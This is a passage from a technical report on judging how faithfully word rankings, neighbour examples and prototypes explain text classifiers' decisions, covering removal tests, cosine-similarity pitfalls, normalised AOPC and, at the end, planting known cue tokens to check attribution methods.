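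A more basic difficulty arises if a separate neural network chooses the class, as the application allows. The list then depends on that network only through the label and any word embeddings it shares with the method, so the method can produce a reasonable-looking list for whichever label it receives. Suppose the network sent every message of more than ten words to Billing. A long message containing "payment", "invoice" and "error" would get the same scores as before, although none of the three words influenced the decision. If the network chose Technical instead, all three scores would change sign, and "error" would rank first.

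The scores are evidence that certain words resemble a class in a particular embedding space, which is closer to the association claim than to the removal claim. Boxwell and colleagues write that the list indicates which words were "most and least influential to the ML model" and that displaying it "effectively opens the 'black box'". Neither statement follows from the method when a separate network classifies the text.

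*Interpreting Text Classification Predictions Through Deterministic Extraction of Prominent N-Grams* (2021) applied a similar design earlier. It takes the label from the classifier, then chooses phrases to explain it by comparing embeddings of the phrases, the document and the label.

### Word scores from a neural network's neighbours

Neighbours can also provide word scores that do depend on the classifier's decision. Wallace, Feng and Boyd-Graber (2018), in *Interpreting Neural Networks With Nearest Neighbors*, used deep k-nearest neighbours. After ordinary training, they ran every training text through the network and stored its embedding at each layer. To classify a new text, they found its 75 nearest neighbours at each layer and used the neighbours' labels instead of the network's output step. Accuracy changed by at most 0.4 percentage points on six tasks.

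Conformity is the share of neighbours that belong to the predicted class. Wallace and colleagues scored each word by leaving it out and measuring the fall in conformity rather than in probability.

In a set of film reviews whose sentences averaged about 20 words, the conformity method highlighted an average of 3.65 words per sentence, compared with 5.79 for the probability method and 5.32 for gradient times input. Part of this difference is probably because conformity changes only when the mix of labels among the neighbours changes, so small effects that would change a probability can leave it unchanged.

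The conformity method also handled some words in context better. Wallace and colleagues took positive reviews containing "great" and replaced it with phrases such as "terribly wonderful", where "terribly" strengthens the praise. They then ranked the words in each of the 66 resulting texts from most negative to most positive. "Terribly" had an average rank of 7.9 with conformity, 1.68 with probability and 1.1 with gradients, so the other two methods usually ranked it as the most negative word or close to it.

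Wallace and colleagues prefer the conformity result because "terribly wonderful" is praise, but this mainly shows that the result is plausible. If deleting "terribly" raises the original network's probability for "positive", then a negative score accurately describes that network. The conformity scores describe a different classifier, which uses the same trained layers but predicts by a vote among neighbours.

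When a review expresses approval in several ways, the method may not give any word a high score, just as leaving out one word at a time gave both "refund" and "reimbursement" a score of zero.

Wallace and colleagues also looked at the neighbours for film reviews and for a task about whether one sentence follows from another. The neighbours were good enough to classify the texts, but the researchers did not find examples that a person could make sense of, so the neighbours did not explain the classifications.

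### Testing whether a similar example explains a prediction

Hanawa, Yokoi and colleagues (2020), in *Evaluation of Similarity-Based Explanations*, proposed three minimum requirements for explaining a prediction by showing a similar training example:

- Model randomisation: if an untrained network with random weights replaces the trained one, the ranking of training examples should change. A ranking that stays the same ignores the model.
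- Identical class: the top example should have the same class as the prediction.
- Identical subclass: if a class contains distinct groups, the top example should come from the same group as the text. To test this, Hanawa and colleagues merged the existing classes at random into two larger ones, trained a new model on those, and checked whether the top example came from the same original class.

They compared fourteen ways of choosing the example. The simplest compare the input texts without using the model. Others compare the embeddings in the network's last hidden layer. A third group compares gradients of the loss, which are similar for two examples if training on them would push the network's weights in similar directions.

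One method in that last group, the influence function, estimates how much the network's error on the new text would grow if a training example had been left out. The table gives the results of four methods on an LSTM that classified news headlines into four topics. The column for the first test shows the correlation between the rankings from the trained and untrained networks, so a number near 0 is good. The other columns show how often the top example passed.

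| Method | Model randomisation | Same class | Same subclass |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cosine of the inputs | 1.00 | 0.47 | 0.49 |
| Cosine of the last layer | 0.07 | 0.85 | 0.54 |
| Influence function | 0.03 | 0.24 | 0.25 |
| Cosine of the gradients | 0.01 | 1.00 | 0.65 |

With four topics of similar size, a random example would have the right class about 25 percent of the time, so the influence function did no better than chance. Hanawa and colleagues traced this to a few training examples with very large gradients, which ranked highest for many different texts. They recommend the cosine of the gradients, which removes the effect of gradient size and did best on average across their text, image and table datasets.

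The last layer's score of 0.54 on the subclass test is close to chance if each merged class contains two topics, since picking any example from the right merged class would then succeed half the time. The layer apparently kept little information about the original topics beyond what it needed for the two new labels. A nearest neighbour from that layer may therefore be a good sign of which class the network chose but otherwise have little in common with the text.

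The perfect score for gradients on the class test also needs a closer look. For logistic regression, Hanawa and colleagues show that the cosine of two gradients is a product:

$$\cos(r, r') \cdot \cos(x, x')$$

Here x and x′ are the two inputs, and r and r′ are their prediction errors, which are the predicted class probabilities with 1 subtracted from the probability of the labelled class. For the new text, the predicted class serves as the label.

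Suppose the classifier gives the new message 0.80 for Billing, 0.15 for Technical and 0.05 for Sales, so r is (−0.20, 0.15, 0.05). For a stored Technical message with probabilities of 0.3, 0.6 and 0.1, r′ is (0.3, −0.4, 0.1) and the first factor is −0.88. If the two messages contained the same words, the product would be −0.88. A stored Billing message with probabilities of 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1 has a first factor of almost 1, so it would rank higher even if it shared few words with the new message.

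The calculation uses the labels, which pushes examples whose label differs from the prediction down the list. This makes the identical class test easy to pass. It also hides a useful warning, because a user checking a Billing prediction would want to know that a nearly identical message is labelled Technical.

Hanawa and colleagues regard the two class tests as tests of plausibility and only the randomisation test as a test of faithfulness. The randomisation test is weak, since it shows only that a ranking depends on the model, not that it reflects how the model decides. But a method that compares words with class vectors alongside a separate network could fail even this test, because randomising the rest of the network would not change the ranking if the label and the word embeddings stayed the same.

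The influence function's poor results don't show that it fails to find the most influential training examples, because those examples don't have to resemble the new text. Similarly, a medical student's most important lesson may have been about a patient unlike the current one.

One of their examples shows how the requirements can conflict. The network correctly classified a headline about John Kerry widening his lead in a California poll as world news. By the cosine of the last layer, the most similar training headline was about a hurricane approaching Florida, labelled science and technology. By the cosine of the gradients, it was about a poll that had George W. Bush ahead of Kerry. The cosine of the input words, which doesn't use the network, gave the same result. The hurricane headline is the least convincing match, but it may be the most informative about the network, because it shows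 that the network gave two unrelated stories similar embeddings.

### Prototypes

A prototype is a learned embedding that stands for a recurring pattern, such as praise for a clean room. It is more general than a stored text but more specific than a class vector, since one class can have many prototypes. Text classifiers such as ProtoryNet (2023) and ProtoLens (2024) use similarity to prototypes when choosing a label. *Making Sense of LLM Decisions* (Wei, Fazli and Zhu, 2026) instead trains a separate prototype model, ProtoSurE, to imitate a large language model, and uses ProtoSurE's calculations to explain the language model's labels.

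ProtoSurE splits a text into sentences and turns each one into an embedding, giving more weight to tokens that an attribution method found important for the language model. It compares each sentence with every prototype, multiplies the cosines by learned weights for each class, and adds up the results. Wei and colleagues illustrate this with a hotel review, showing only the main prototype for each sentence:

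| Subject of the sentence | Prototype | Cosine | Weight for "positive" | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spotless room, comfortable bed | Cleanliness | 0.92 | 0.95 | 0.87 |
| Helpful staff | Service | 0.88 | 0.80 | 0.70 |
| Good breakfast | Breakfast | 0.75 | 0.60 | 0.45 |

The total is 2.02 for "positive" and 0.45 for "negative". These contributions are exact for ProtoSurE, which is an additive classifier over sentences, but they explain the language model only to the extent that ProtoSurE imitates it accurately.

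ProtoSurE gave the same label as the language model 89.6 percent of the time on average, across four language models and four datasets. For about one text in ten, it would therefore be explaining a label that the language model did not give. Agreement ranged from about 99 percent for one model on hotel reviews to 70 percent for another on encyclopedia topics. The easier tasks needed little data to reach high agreement. With Llama 3.1 8B and hotel reviews, 128 texts were enough for 96.5 percent agreement, compared with 98.4 percent for 1,024 texts.

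ProtoSurE and the language model it explains can give a review the same label for different reasons. The language model might call the review positive because the words "exceeded expectations" appear anywhere in the text, while ProtoSurE reaches the same label through a breakfast prototype. Wei and colleagues therefore also removed the sentences that ProtoSurE ranked highest and measured how far the language model's probability fell. The average drop was about 0.19, compared with 0.14 for Integrated Gradients, the next best method. This is better evidence than agreement between labels because it measures a change in the model being explained.

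The results for GPT-4o-mini on hotel reviews were much weaker. Removing the top sentences lowered the probability by 0.005, compared with 0.004 when GPT-4o-mini picked the sentences itself. Neither choice made much difference, perhaps because the remaining sentences were also positive, but Wei and colleagues present this as another case where ProtoSurE did better.

The names given to prototypes may not fully describe them. ProtoSurE's prototypes start as the centres of clusters of training sentences and then move during training. The system shows users each prototype as the training sentence closest to it. "Cleanliness" is a person's summary of such a sentence, and the prototype may also respond to something else, such as enthusiastic adjectives. Wei and colleagues tried between 10 and 4,000 prototypes and found that larger numbers generally improved faithfulness, but 4,000 prototypes are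 too many to inspect by hand.

### When cosine similarity is arbitrary

These methods all assume that a high cosine means two texts or words are alike. Steck, Ekanadham and Kallus (2024) show in *Is Cosine-Similarity of Embeddings Really About Similarity?* that this assumption can fail badly. They studied recommendation systems that give each user and item an embedding and predict a user's interest in an item from the dot product of their embeddings, which is the numerator of the cosine formula.

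Two items with the embeddings (1, 1) and (1, −1) have a cosine of 0. Multiplying the first number in every item's embedding by 3 and dividing the first number in every user's embedding by 3 leaves every prediction unchanged, but the items become (3, 1) and (3, −1), with a cosine of 0.8. Doing the reverse gives a cosine of −0.8. The two items could therefore appear unrelated, similar or nearly opposite in the same system.

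Steck and colleagues prove that one common way of training such systems does not determine which of these scalings is right. In an extreme case, one scaling gives every pair of different items a cosine of zero. Another common training method does produce a unique scaling, but they leave open whether its cosines are the most meaningful.

Their proofs cover only linear models. They expect deep networks to have similar or worse problems, and the same arithmetic applies to the last layer of many text classifiers. If the class scores are weighted sums of the numbers in that layer, tripling one of those numbers for every text and dividing the matching weights by 3 leaves all the class scores the same but can change the nearest neighbours. Training produces one particular set of numbers, but not necessarily one that makes the cosines meaningful.

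Bouhsine (2026), in *In Defense of Cosine Similarity*, replies that the problem comes from the training. If training keeps every embedding at length 1, as it does for many modern text encoders, the dimensions can't be rescaled arbitrarily, because that would change the lengths. Setting the lengths to 1 after training doesn't help, because the arbitrary scaling has already changed the directions.

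Bouhsine's proof misses some special cases. The items (0.707, 0.707) and (0.707, −0.707) both have length 1 and a cosine of 0. Multiplying each item's first number by 1.225 and its second by 0.707 gives (0.866, 0.5) and (0.866, −0.5), which still have length 1 but have a cosine of 0.5. In a large and varied collection of embeddings, though, this rescaling would almost certainly change some of the lengths, so the practical advice holds. Neighbours from an encoder trained with cosine similarity are safer to interpret than those from the last layer of an ordinary classifier, although a separate encoder may not be the model that made the decision.

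Cosine similarity can mislead even when it is well defined. Zhou, Ethayarajh and colleagues found in *Problems with Cosine as a Measure of Embedding Similarity* that cosines between BERT embeddings understate the similarity of frequent words, compared with human judgements. Ranking words by their closeness to a class could therefore place common words too low. Embeddings can also point in similar directions, so that even unrelated texts have high cosines. *Anisotropy Decides Cosine vs. Rank Metrics for Text Embeddings* (2026) offers a check for whether cosine is reliable for a given encoder. Without such a check, "97 percent similar to Billing" means little unless the display also gives the figures for the other classes.

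### In which respect two texts are alike

Even a reliable neighbour doesn't show why the network placed two texts close together. The Kerry and hurricane headlines both name a US state and both end with the name of the news agency Reuters. Either feature, or something else, could have brought them together. A reader who sees two similar texts will usually notice a shared subject first, and may assume that the classifier relied on it.

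Splitting the cosine into parts is one way to be more specific. Yamagiwa, Oyama and Shimodaira (2024), in *Revisiting Cosine Similarity via Normalized ICA-transformed Embeddings*, do this with independent component analysis, which finds new axes for a set of embeddings. Each embedding then has large values on only a few axes, which makes the axes easier to interpret. If the embeddings are scaled to length 1, the cosine of two embeddings is found by multiplying their values on each axis and adding the products.

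Suppose two of the axes represent money and software faults, and the customer message has the values 0.8 and 0.6 on them. One stored message has the values 1 and 0, and another has 0.28 and 0.96. Both have a cosine of 0.80 with the customer message, so a plain list of neighbours would show them as equally similar. But the first message's similarity comes entirely from money, while 72 percent of the second's comes from software faults.

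This only works if people can name the axes correctly. Independent component analysis also usually rescales the embeddings before finding the new axes, so the cosine it splits up may differ from the one used to select the neighbour.

Another option is to change the text and search again. If deleting "crashed" from the customer message replaces the Technical neighbours with Billing ones, the word was part of what made the message similar to the Technical texts. Martens and Provost's search can also find the smallest set of words whose removal changes the vote, because it needs only the classifier's outputs. In the earlier table, the vote changes if a Technical neighbour replaces just one Billing neighbour, so the set might be a single word.

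Showing the closest example from the runner-up class also helps. If the closest Billing and Technical messages both mention a crash, the crash can't be what separates them, and the reader can look for another difference. For the Kerry headline, one could delete the agency's name and see whether the hurricane story is still the nearest neighbour. If it isn't, the two headlines were neighbours partly because of where they were published, which is unrelated to their topic.

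## Testing a ranking by removing and replacing words

Whatever method produced a ranking, anyone who can run the classifier can check it. If the words at the top really mattered, taking them out should change the output more than taking out other words would. This check, the removal test, has four steps:

1. Choose how many of the top-ranked words to test, as a number or as a share of the text.
2. Run the classifier on the text without those words, or on those words alone.
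3. Record how much the probability or the class score of the predicted class changes.
4. Do the same with random sets of the same number of words, and compare.

It is best to settle the first step before seeing any results, because the number of words can decide the outcome.

### Comprehensiveness and sufficiency

DeYoung, Jain and colleagues (2019), in *ERASER*, defined the two measures that most later work uses. Let p(x) be the probability of the predicted class for the full text x, and let r be the set of top-ranked words. Then

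$$\text{comprehensiveness} = p(x) - p(x \text{ without } r)$$

$$\text{sufficiency} = p(x) - p(r \text{ alone})$$

A good ranking should have high comprehensiveness, because removing the important words should hurt the prediction, and low sufficiency, because those words alone should be enough to preserve it.

In the customer message about the double charge, "refund" contributes 1.4 and "charged" 0.9 to a Billing score of 3. Suppose "invoice" contributes the remaining 0.7, and "crashed" and "app" supply all of Technical's score of 1. Removing the three Billing words lowers the probability of Billing from 84 to 21 percent, so their comprehensiveness is 0.63. Keeping only those three words raises it to 91 percent, because this removes "crashed" and "app". Their sufficiency is therefore −0.07, which is better than the 0 they would score if the probability stayed the same.

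A set of words can do well on one measure and badly on the other. If a text contains both "refund" and "reimbursement", and either is enough for the full Billing score, keeping only "refund" preserves the prediction, but removing it changes nothing because "reimbursement" remains. If a classifier needs both "credit" and "card", removing "credit" changes the prediction, but keeping only "credit" doesn't preserve it.

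Neither measure depends on the order of the words within the set. To test the order, one can remove the top word, then the top two, and so on, and average the falls in probability:

$$\text{AOPC} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\bigl[p(x) - p(x \text{ without the top } i \text{ words})\bigr]$$

AOPC stands for "area over the perturbation curve". The curve plots the probability against the number of words removed, so the area above it is large if the probability drops early. In the example, the three falls are 0.27, 0.49 and 0.63, which average 0.47. The same three words in reverse order would score only 0.36. Removing words from the bottom of the ranking upward gives a corresponding version of sufficiency.

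DeYoung and colleagues removed the top 1, 5, 10, 20 and 50 percent of tokens instead of one word at a time, because their texts varied greatly in length.

Sun scores explanations using the predicted class rather than its probability. An explanation earns a point on one measure if removing its top words changes the predicted class, and a point on the other if those words alone are enough to keep it, so higher is better on both. This version is easier to explain to someone affected by a decision, but it ignores a fall in the predicted class's probability from 99 to 51 percent. Sun also makes every method remove the same number of tokens. Otherwise, a method that ranks phrases would remove more text than one that ranks single words, and would look better for that reason alone.

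### Comparing with random words

A comprehensiveness of 0.18 is hard to interpret without a baseline, so DeYoung and colleagues also scored random rankings, averaging over ten runs. The table shows their results for film reviews and for the task of deciding whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it, or does neither.

| Ranking | Reviews: comprehensiveness | Reviews: sufficiency | Sentence pairs: comprehensiveness | Sentence pairs: sufficiency |
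|---|---|---|---|---|
| LIME | 0.187 | 0.093 | 0.437 | 0.389 |
| Gradient | 0.142 | 0.112 | 0.180 | 0.472 |
| Attention | 0.129 | 0.097 | 0.105 | 0.583 |
| Random | 0.058 | 0.330 | 0.081 | 0.487 |

On the reviews, all three methods clearly beat random rankings. On the sentence pairs, attention was barely better than random at finding words whose removal weakened the prediction, and worse than random at finding words that could support the prediction alone. The gradient's score of 0.180 on the sentence pairs is about twice the random score there, while LIME's similar score of 0.187 on the reviews is three times the random score for the reviews.

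These averages show how methods compare over a whole dataset. They don't show whether one text's list beats chance. Basu and Chakraborty (2026), in *ICE*, turn the comparison into a statistical test. They keep the top-ranked tokens, delete or replace the rest, and calculate how much of the prediction survives:

$$\text{share retained} = \frac{s(\text{kept words}) - s(\text{empty input})}{s(\text{full text}) - s(\text{empty input})}$$

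Here, s is the classifier's score for the predicted class. Subtracting the score for an empty input removes any bias the classifier has toward that class before it processes any text.

In their example, a classifier calls "a gorgeous, witty, seductive movie" positive with a score of 0.78, and the explanation highlights "gorgeous" and "seductive". Those two words alone score 0.72 and an empty input scores 0.50, so the share retained is 0.22 divided by 0.28, or 79 percent. Repeating the calculation for 50 random pairs of words shows whether 79 percent is high. If the highlighted pair beats 46 of the 50, its win rate is 92 percent.

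The p-value is the chance that a random choice would do at least this well. To estimate it, they count the random sets that do at least as well, add 1, and divide by 51. With four such sets, p is 5/51, or about 0.10, so beating 92 percent of the random sets is weaker evidence than it sounds. Judging a single text takes more than 50 random sets, since the lowest p-value possible with 50 is about 0.02.

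Very short texts are also a problem because a random set can match the highlighted one, and the test doesn't count a tie as a win. Five words make only ten different pairs, so about five of the 50 random sets would be the highlighted pair itself. If the test keeps one word out of five, a ranking no better than chance wins only 40 percent of the time on average. Such ties are rare in a sentence of 20 words.

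### What happens when the kind of removal changes

In the same example, Basu and Chakraborty replace the other words instead of deleting them. They draw the replacements from other texts in the dataset, excluding words known to signal a label. The classifier's input becomes "gorgeous a seductive an". The score falls to 0.61, the share retained to 39 percent, and the win rate to 68 percent. They call this result "weakly faithful", although by their own cutoffs anything above 60 percent is faithful.

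They ran both versions on seven language models and four English tasks: short film reviews, long film reviews, sentence pairs and news topics. For each task they used 500 texts, kept the top 20 percent of tokens, and tested rankings from attention weights and from gradients.

Basu and Chakraborty tested attention on 28 combinations of model and task, counting a win rate above 55 percent as positive evidence. When words were replaced instead of deleted, four combinations lost their positive result and one gained it. The largest change was for Llama 3.2 on sentence pairs, where attention's win rate fell from 86 to 43 percent. The gradient's win rate for the same model and task barely changed, from about 84 to 83 percent. The two methods therefore looked about equally good under deletion, but attention did worse than chance under replacement.

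That gap is extreme. On the three tasks with short texts, the median gap was 1.7 points, and deletion gave the higher figure about two-thirds of the time. On the long reviews, replacement gave the higher figure for four of the seven models. Basu and Chakraborty suggest that deleting 80 percent of a long review damages it badly, while replacement keeps its length.

When tokens were deleted, 18 of the 56 combinations of model, task and method had a win rate below 50 percent, meaning that the top-ranked tokens usually preserved the prediction less well than random ones. Fourteen of the 18 used gradients. In some film reviews, the gradient method ranked "a" first and the adjectives low, and its top-ranked tokens did worse than every random set. But half of the 18 win rates were within five percentage points of 50 percent, which is about the margin of error that Basu and Chakraborty report for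 similar results, so fewer combinations clearly failed. One that did was GPT-2 with gradients on sentence pairs, which had a win rate of 29.5 percent.

They also checked whether explanations that agree with people are more faithful. For three of the models, they measured how much the top-ranked tokens in each sentence pair overlapped with the words that annotators had marked. The correlation between this overlap and the win rate stayed between −0.04 and 0.04. With about 350 to 490 texts per model, the study could easily have missed a correlation below about 0.14. The results therefore rule out a strong link on this task, but not a weak one, so agreement with human markings is a poor substitute for a removal test.

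All seven models are small, with 1.5 to 8 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts), and the oldest, GPT-2, dates from 2019. Some could hardly do the tasks. GPT-2 classified between 31 and 34 percent of the sentence pairs correctly, about the rate expected from guessing among three labels. An explanation can be faithful to a model that guesses, but these results may not carry over to the much larger models now in use.

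Attention's win rate also varied with the wording of the instruction to GPT-2, ranging from 43 to 73 percent on short film reviews. On German texts, the same model's attention had a win rate of 47 percent when the test kept the top 10 percent of tokens and 67 percent when it kept half. Reports of removal tests should therefore state the wording of any instruction, the number of words kept, and the kind of removal.

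The random sets make the test take about 50 times as much computation as a single measurement. For these models, the test took roughly 15 minutes per model and dataset on one graphics card. Basu and Chakraborty have not validated versions that need less computation for models with 70 billion parameters or more.

They did use larger models for a related comparison, in which they removed sentences from the models' written reasoning instead of words from a text. For 120 combinations of model, task and measure, they checked whether the raw score was above 0.5 and whether the win rate was above 55 percent. The two results differed in 53 cases, and in 49 of those only the raw score was above its cutoff. For a 70-billion-parameter Llama model on film reviews, removing the chosen sentences gave a comprehensiveness of 0.86, but the win rate was only 20 percent because removing random sentences usually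 did more damage. The count of 53 depends on the cutoff for raw scores, but with any cutoff, raw scores can't show whether removing random sentences does as much damage.

### Shortened texts are unlike the training data

A classifier is trained on whole sentences, and that training doesn't determine how it should handle a fragment like "gorgeous seductive". When removing words changes its output, the cause may be the loss of important words or the oddness of the remaining text.

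In *Robust Infidelity*, Crothers, Viktor and Japkowicz (2023) give an example from a positive film review, "The beautiful images and solemn words". They replaced words with the symbol for an unknown word, in order of their Integrated Gradients scores. Replacing "beautiful", "images" and "solemn" lowered the probability of "positive" from 99 to 72 percent, but replacing "The" and "and" as well raised it to 95 percent. Deleting the words instead gave a similar result, and the classifier rated the single word "words" 95 percent positive. The ranking looks sensible, but it would get the lowest possible score on a test that removes words until the class changes.

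Crothers and colleagues also compared the embeddings of masked texts with the average embedding of the original dataset. The more tokens they masked, the further the embeddings moved from that average, for both classifiers and on all four datasets.

*The Out-of-Distribution Problem in Explainability and Search Methods for Feature Importance Explanations* (2021) argued for testing explanations only with altered texts that resemble the training data. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) includes this requirement in its definition of faithfulness. Word scores must correctly predict the effect of changing the input, and the model must have been trained on inputs changed in that way. By this definition, deleting words from an ordinary classifier's input can't establish faithfulness.

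That is a strict standard. Random sets already remove part of the problem, because a text missing four random words is also unnatural. But some of the problem remains, because a sentence can still read normally without four adjectives, while removing four function words leaves a jumble.

One solution is to make altered texts familiar to the classifier. *Faithfulness Measurable Masked Language Models* (2023) does this by including masked texts when training the classifier for its task. Performance did not fall on any of 16 datasets, and masked texts passed a statistical check for whether they were normal input for the resulting model. The method takes little extra work for someone who is about to train a classifier anyway. A classifier already in use would have to be replaced, and the test results would apply only to the replacement.

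*F-Fidelity* (2024) also fine-tunes a model to cope with altered inputs, but uses that model only for evaluation. It checks the method by adding increasing amounts of random noise to an explanation, which produces a set of explanations whose correct order from best to worst is known. On images, time series and text, F-Fidelity recovered that order more reliably than earlier tests. Basu and Chakraborty say the fine-tuning takes hours for each dataset. They also object that the result describes how the model would behave if it could handle altered inputs, while an auditor needs to know about the model people are using.

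Basu and Chakraborty's own fix is to replace words instead of deleting them, which takes minutes and does not change the model. But replacement produces text like "gorgeous a seductive an", which is no more natural than the "gorgeous seductive" left by deletion, except in its length. The replacement words can also point to a label themselves. Basu and Chakraborty found words that might signal a label in 3.7 percent of 490 altered texts, and their filter for news topics did not block any topic words. Win rates for the affected texts differed from those for the other texts by 3 points, which could be chance.

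Replacing words with a mask symbol is reasonable for models such as BERT, whose original training includes mask symbols, but it is a bad choice for models trained without them. With GPT-2 on short film reviews, attention won 60 percent of comparisons when the other tokens were deleted, but only 13 percent when they were replaced with an unknown-word or padding symbol.

*Back to the Baseline* (2025) shows that the choice of replacement also strongly affects how attribution methods rank on removal tests. One reason is that some methods compute scores by removing words. If leave-one-out scores come from replacing each word with a mask, a test that uses the same mask gives them an advantage, because it repeats part of their calculation. Using a different replacement in the test is fairer.

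Basu and Chakraborty recommend reporting at least two kinds of removal and treating any gap between the results as uncertainty. For Qwen 2.5 on sentence pairs, attention did better in about 77 percent of comparisons under both kinds, which is stronger evidence than either figure alone but still not proof. To support treating agreement as a reliable sign, they cite explanations that scored high on both tests and call them "genuinely faithful", but they judged those explanations faithful by the same scores. Independent evidence of faithfulness would have to come from another source, such as a cue known in advance.

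### Scores from different models are not comparable

People also use these measures to argue that one classifier is easier to explain than another. In *Normalized AOPC*, Edin, Motzfeldt and colleagues (2025) found eleven studies at leading conferences that compared AOPC scores across models, and argue that such comparisons can be badly wrong.

They show this with four simple models. Each takes four inputs, a to d, which are 1 if present and 0 if absent, and outputs 1 when all four are present. The table gives the lowest and highest AOPC a ranking of the inputs can get.

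| Output of the model | Lowest | Highest |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2a + 0.3b + 0.1c + 0.4d | 0.50 | 0.75 |
| 0.1b + 0.7c + 0.2d | 0.35 | 0.90 |
| 0.7 if a or b, plus 0.3 if c or d | 0.325 | 0.60 |
| 0.7 if a and b, plus 0.3 if c and d | 0.65 | 0.925 |

The first two models are additive, so each input's exact contribution is known. A ranking by those contributions is as faithful as possible, but it scores 0.75 for the first model and 0.90 for the second, because the second relies mostly on one input. The third model resembles the case of "refund" and "reimbursement". Its best possible ranking scores 0.60, lower than the worst possible ranking for the fourth model.

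Real classifiers differ in the same way. On short reviews of businesses, the highest possible AOPC was around 0.3 for one version of RoBERTa, a close relative of BERT, and around 0.8 for one version of BERT. A score of 0.25 would be close to the best possible for the RoBERTa model but poor for the BERT model.

Edin and colleagues' repair is to rescale each score between its limits:

$$\text{normalised AOPC} = \frac{\text{AOPC} - \text{lowest}}{\text{highest} - \text{lowest}}$$

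An AOPC of 0.55 becomes 0.20 for the first model in the table and 0.82 for the third. The scores of the perfect rankings for the first two models both become 1.

Finding the limits exactly is practical only for very short texts, because even a text of 12 words has about 479 million possible orders. For longer texts, Edin and colleagues use beam search, which builds up an order one word at a time and keeps only the B most promising partial orders at each step. This takes about B × N² model runs for N words, compared with N runs for a plain AOPC. For a text of 100 words and a B of 5, that is 50,000 runs instead of 100. It took about a minute with BERT on a powerful graphics card, and texts of 512 tokens took about ten minutes each. A B of 5 was enough for most of their datasets, but news topics needed 1,000, perhaps because the prediction changed only when several words were removed together.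 The limits don't depend on the attribution method, so one search per text is enough for all the methods being tested.

Normalisation is more worthwhile for comparing models than for comparing attribution methods. On news topics, the order of the models by comprehensiveness after normalisation had a rank correlation of only 0.25 with the original order. The order of attribution methods within each model barely changed, with a correlation of 0.90. Someone choosing between LIME and Integrated Gradients for one classifier can therefore skip normalisation, but it is needed to support a claim that a new training method makes a classifier more explainable.

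In a case of the second kind, El Kacemi and colleagues added a penalty to the training of a legal classifier to reduce its use of social stereotypes. The sufficiency of its SHAP explanations got worse in all five training runs, while its accuracy stayed the same. A penalty built from shuffled word pairs unrelated to stereotypes had the same effect. Without normalised scores, we can't tell whether SHAP became less faithful to the model or the model began to spread its reliance over more words, as the first model in the table does.

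For some classes, removing words shouldn't change the prediction, and normalisation doesn't solve this problem. Crothers and colleagues tested BERT and RoBERTa on comments that were about 91 percent inoffensive. The two models were almost equally accurate, but masking words in order of importance never changed RoBERTa's prediction for 86 percent of the comments, compared with 9 percent for BERT. Removing words from a polite comment rarely makes it toxic, so RoBERTa's unchanged predictions are arguably better, even though they are scored as failures of the explanation. The same problem affects any default class, such as "everything else", so reporting results for each class separately is safer.

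### Soft masking rewards methods that keep more words

Removing the top 20 percent of words treats a word with a score of 0.9 the same as one with 0.5 if both are in that group. Soft masking instead uses each token's score to set its chance of staying in the text. In the sufficiency test, a token with a score of 0.9 has a 90 percent chance of staying. The test sets the embeddings of the removed tokens to zero and measures how much the model's output changes. The comprehensiveness test reverses the chances, so the same token has a 10 percent chance of staying.

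However, a method can do well by giving every word a high score. *Faithfulness Evaluation for Decoder-only LLM Attributions with Controlled Retained Information* (Huang and Chan, 2026) counted the words each method kept when a Llama model classified long film reviews. Attention and four gradient-based methods kept between 17 and 21 words on average, while random scores kept 80 and the paper's new method kept 62. On the paper's version of the sufficiency measure, where higher is better, random scores got 0.132 and the best established method it tested got 0.089.

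Huang and Chan fix this by making every method keep the same expected share of words. They raise all of a method's scores to whatever power makes their average equal the target share. For example, suppose the target is 0.6 and two words score 0.81 and 0.09, which average 0.45. Taking square roots gives 0.9 and 0.3, which average 0.6, and keeps the words in the same order. They repeat the test for 19 target shares from 5 to 95 percent, with 15 random samples for each, so each measure takes 285 runs per text, and more for texts that a model generates.

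With the shares equal, random scores came last on average on the sufficiency measure, as they should. On the comprehensiveness measure, they beat at least two established methods with each of the two language models. For one of those models, random scores did better on short film reviews than every attribution method in the comparison. In general, the methods beat random scores only when the test kept or removed more than half of the words. Huang and Chan can't tell whether the models need that much context to do the task or whether the methods rank the wrong words highest.

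Their method keeps the number of words the same but doesn't solve the first problem, because a text with some embeddings set to zero is still unlike anything in the training data.

### What a pass shows

Suppose the Billing list passes, meaning that removing "refund", "charged" and "invoice" lowers the probability far more than removing random words does, under both deletion and replacement. Then the classifier's answer for this message depends on those words, at least under those two kinds of removal. This is the removal claim from the start of the report, made more convincing by the comparison with random words.

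Passing these tests may be only weak evidence that the sizes of the scores are right. *The Attribution Contract for Generative Language Models* tested a ranking whose scores did not add up to the change they were supposed to divide. The ranking still beat random orders for 91 percent of the outputs when the test deleted tokens in order of importance, and for 78 percent when the test started with no tokens and inserted them in that order. The size of the mismatch in the sums was only weakly related to how well the ranking did. A claim that depends on the sizes of the scores, such as that "refund" counted twice as much as "charged", therefore needs a test of those sizes. *Probabilistic Attribution For Large Language Models* (2026) uses one called infidelity, alongside comprehensiveness and sufficiency. The infidelity test makes random changes to the text and compares the change in output that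 the word scores predict with the change that occurs. Perfect scores would have an infidelity of 0.

No removal result, including a pass, identifies the rule that connects the words to the class. Basu and Chakraborty note that a model can depend on a misleading cue. The word list for a classifier that relies on a crude shortcut can even get the best scores. If a program assigns a message to the medicine group whenever it contains "pitt", a list with "pitt" at the top would get nearly perfect scores for both comprehensiveness and sufficiency. A list for a classifier that weighs the whole message would score worse on both, because no small set of words decides the class.

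## Testing a ranking against a cue known in advance

We know that "Pitt" belongs at the top of that list only because we know the program's rule. Nobody knows the rule a trained neural classifier follows, so there is no right answer to compare a ranking with. Researchers can create one by planting a cue, which is a token they choose and train the classifier to rely on. They then check whether the ranking puts that token on top.

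### Planting a cue

Bastings, Ebert and colleagues (2021), in *Will You Find These Shortcuts?*, did this with short film reviews, long film reviews and Wikipedia comments that people had labelled toxic or not. Their procedure has six steps:

1. Invent tokens that never occur in the data, such as "#0" and "#1", and a rule that ties them to the labels.
2. Copy some of the texts, insert the tokens at random positions, and set each copy's label by the rule, whatever its original label was. Adding these copies makes the training data 20 percent larger.
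3. Train one classifier on the enlarged data and another of the same type on the original data.
4. Test both on new texts that all contain the cue.
5. Rank the tokens in those texts with each attribution method.
6. Count how many of the cue's tokens are at the top.

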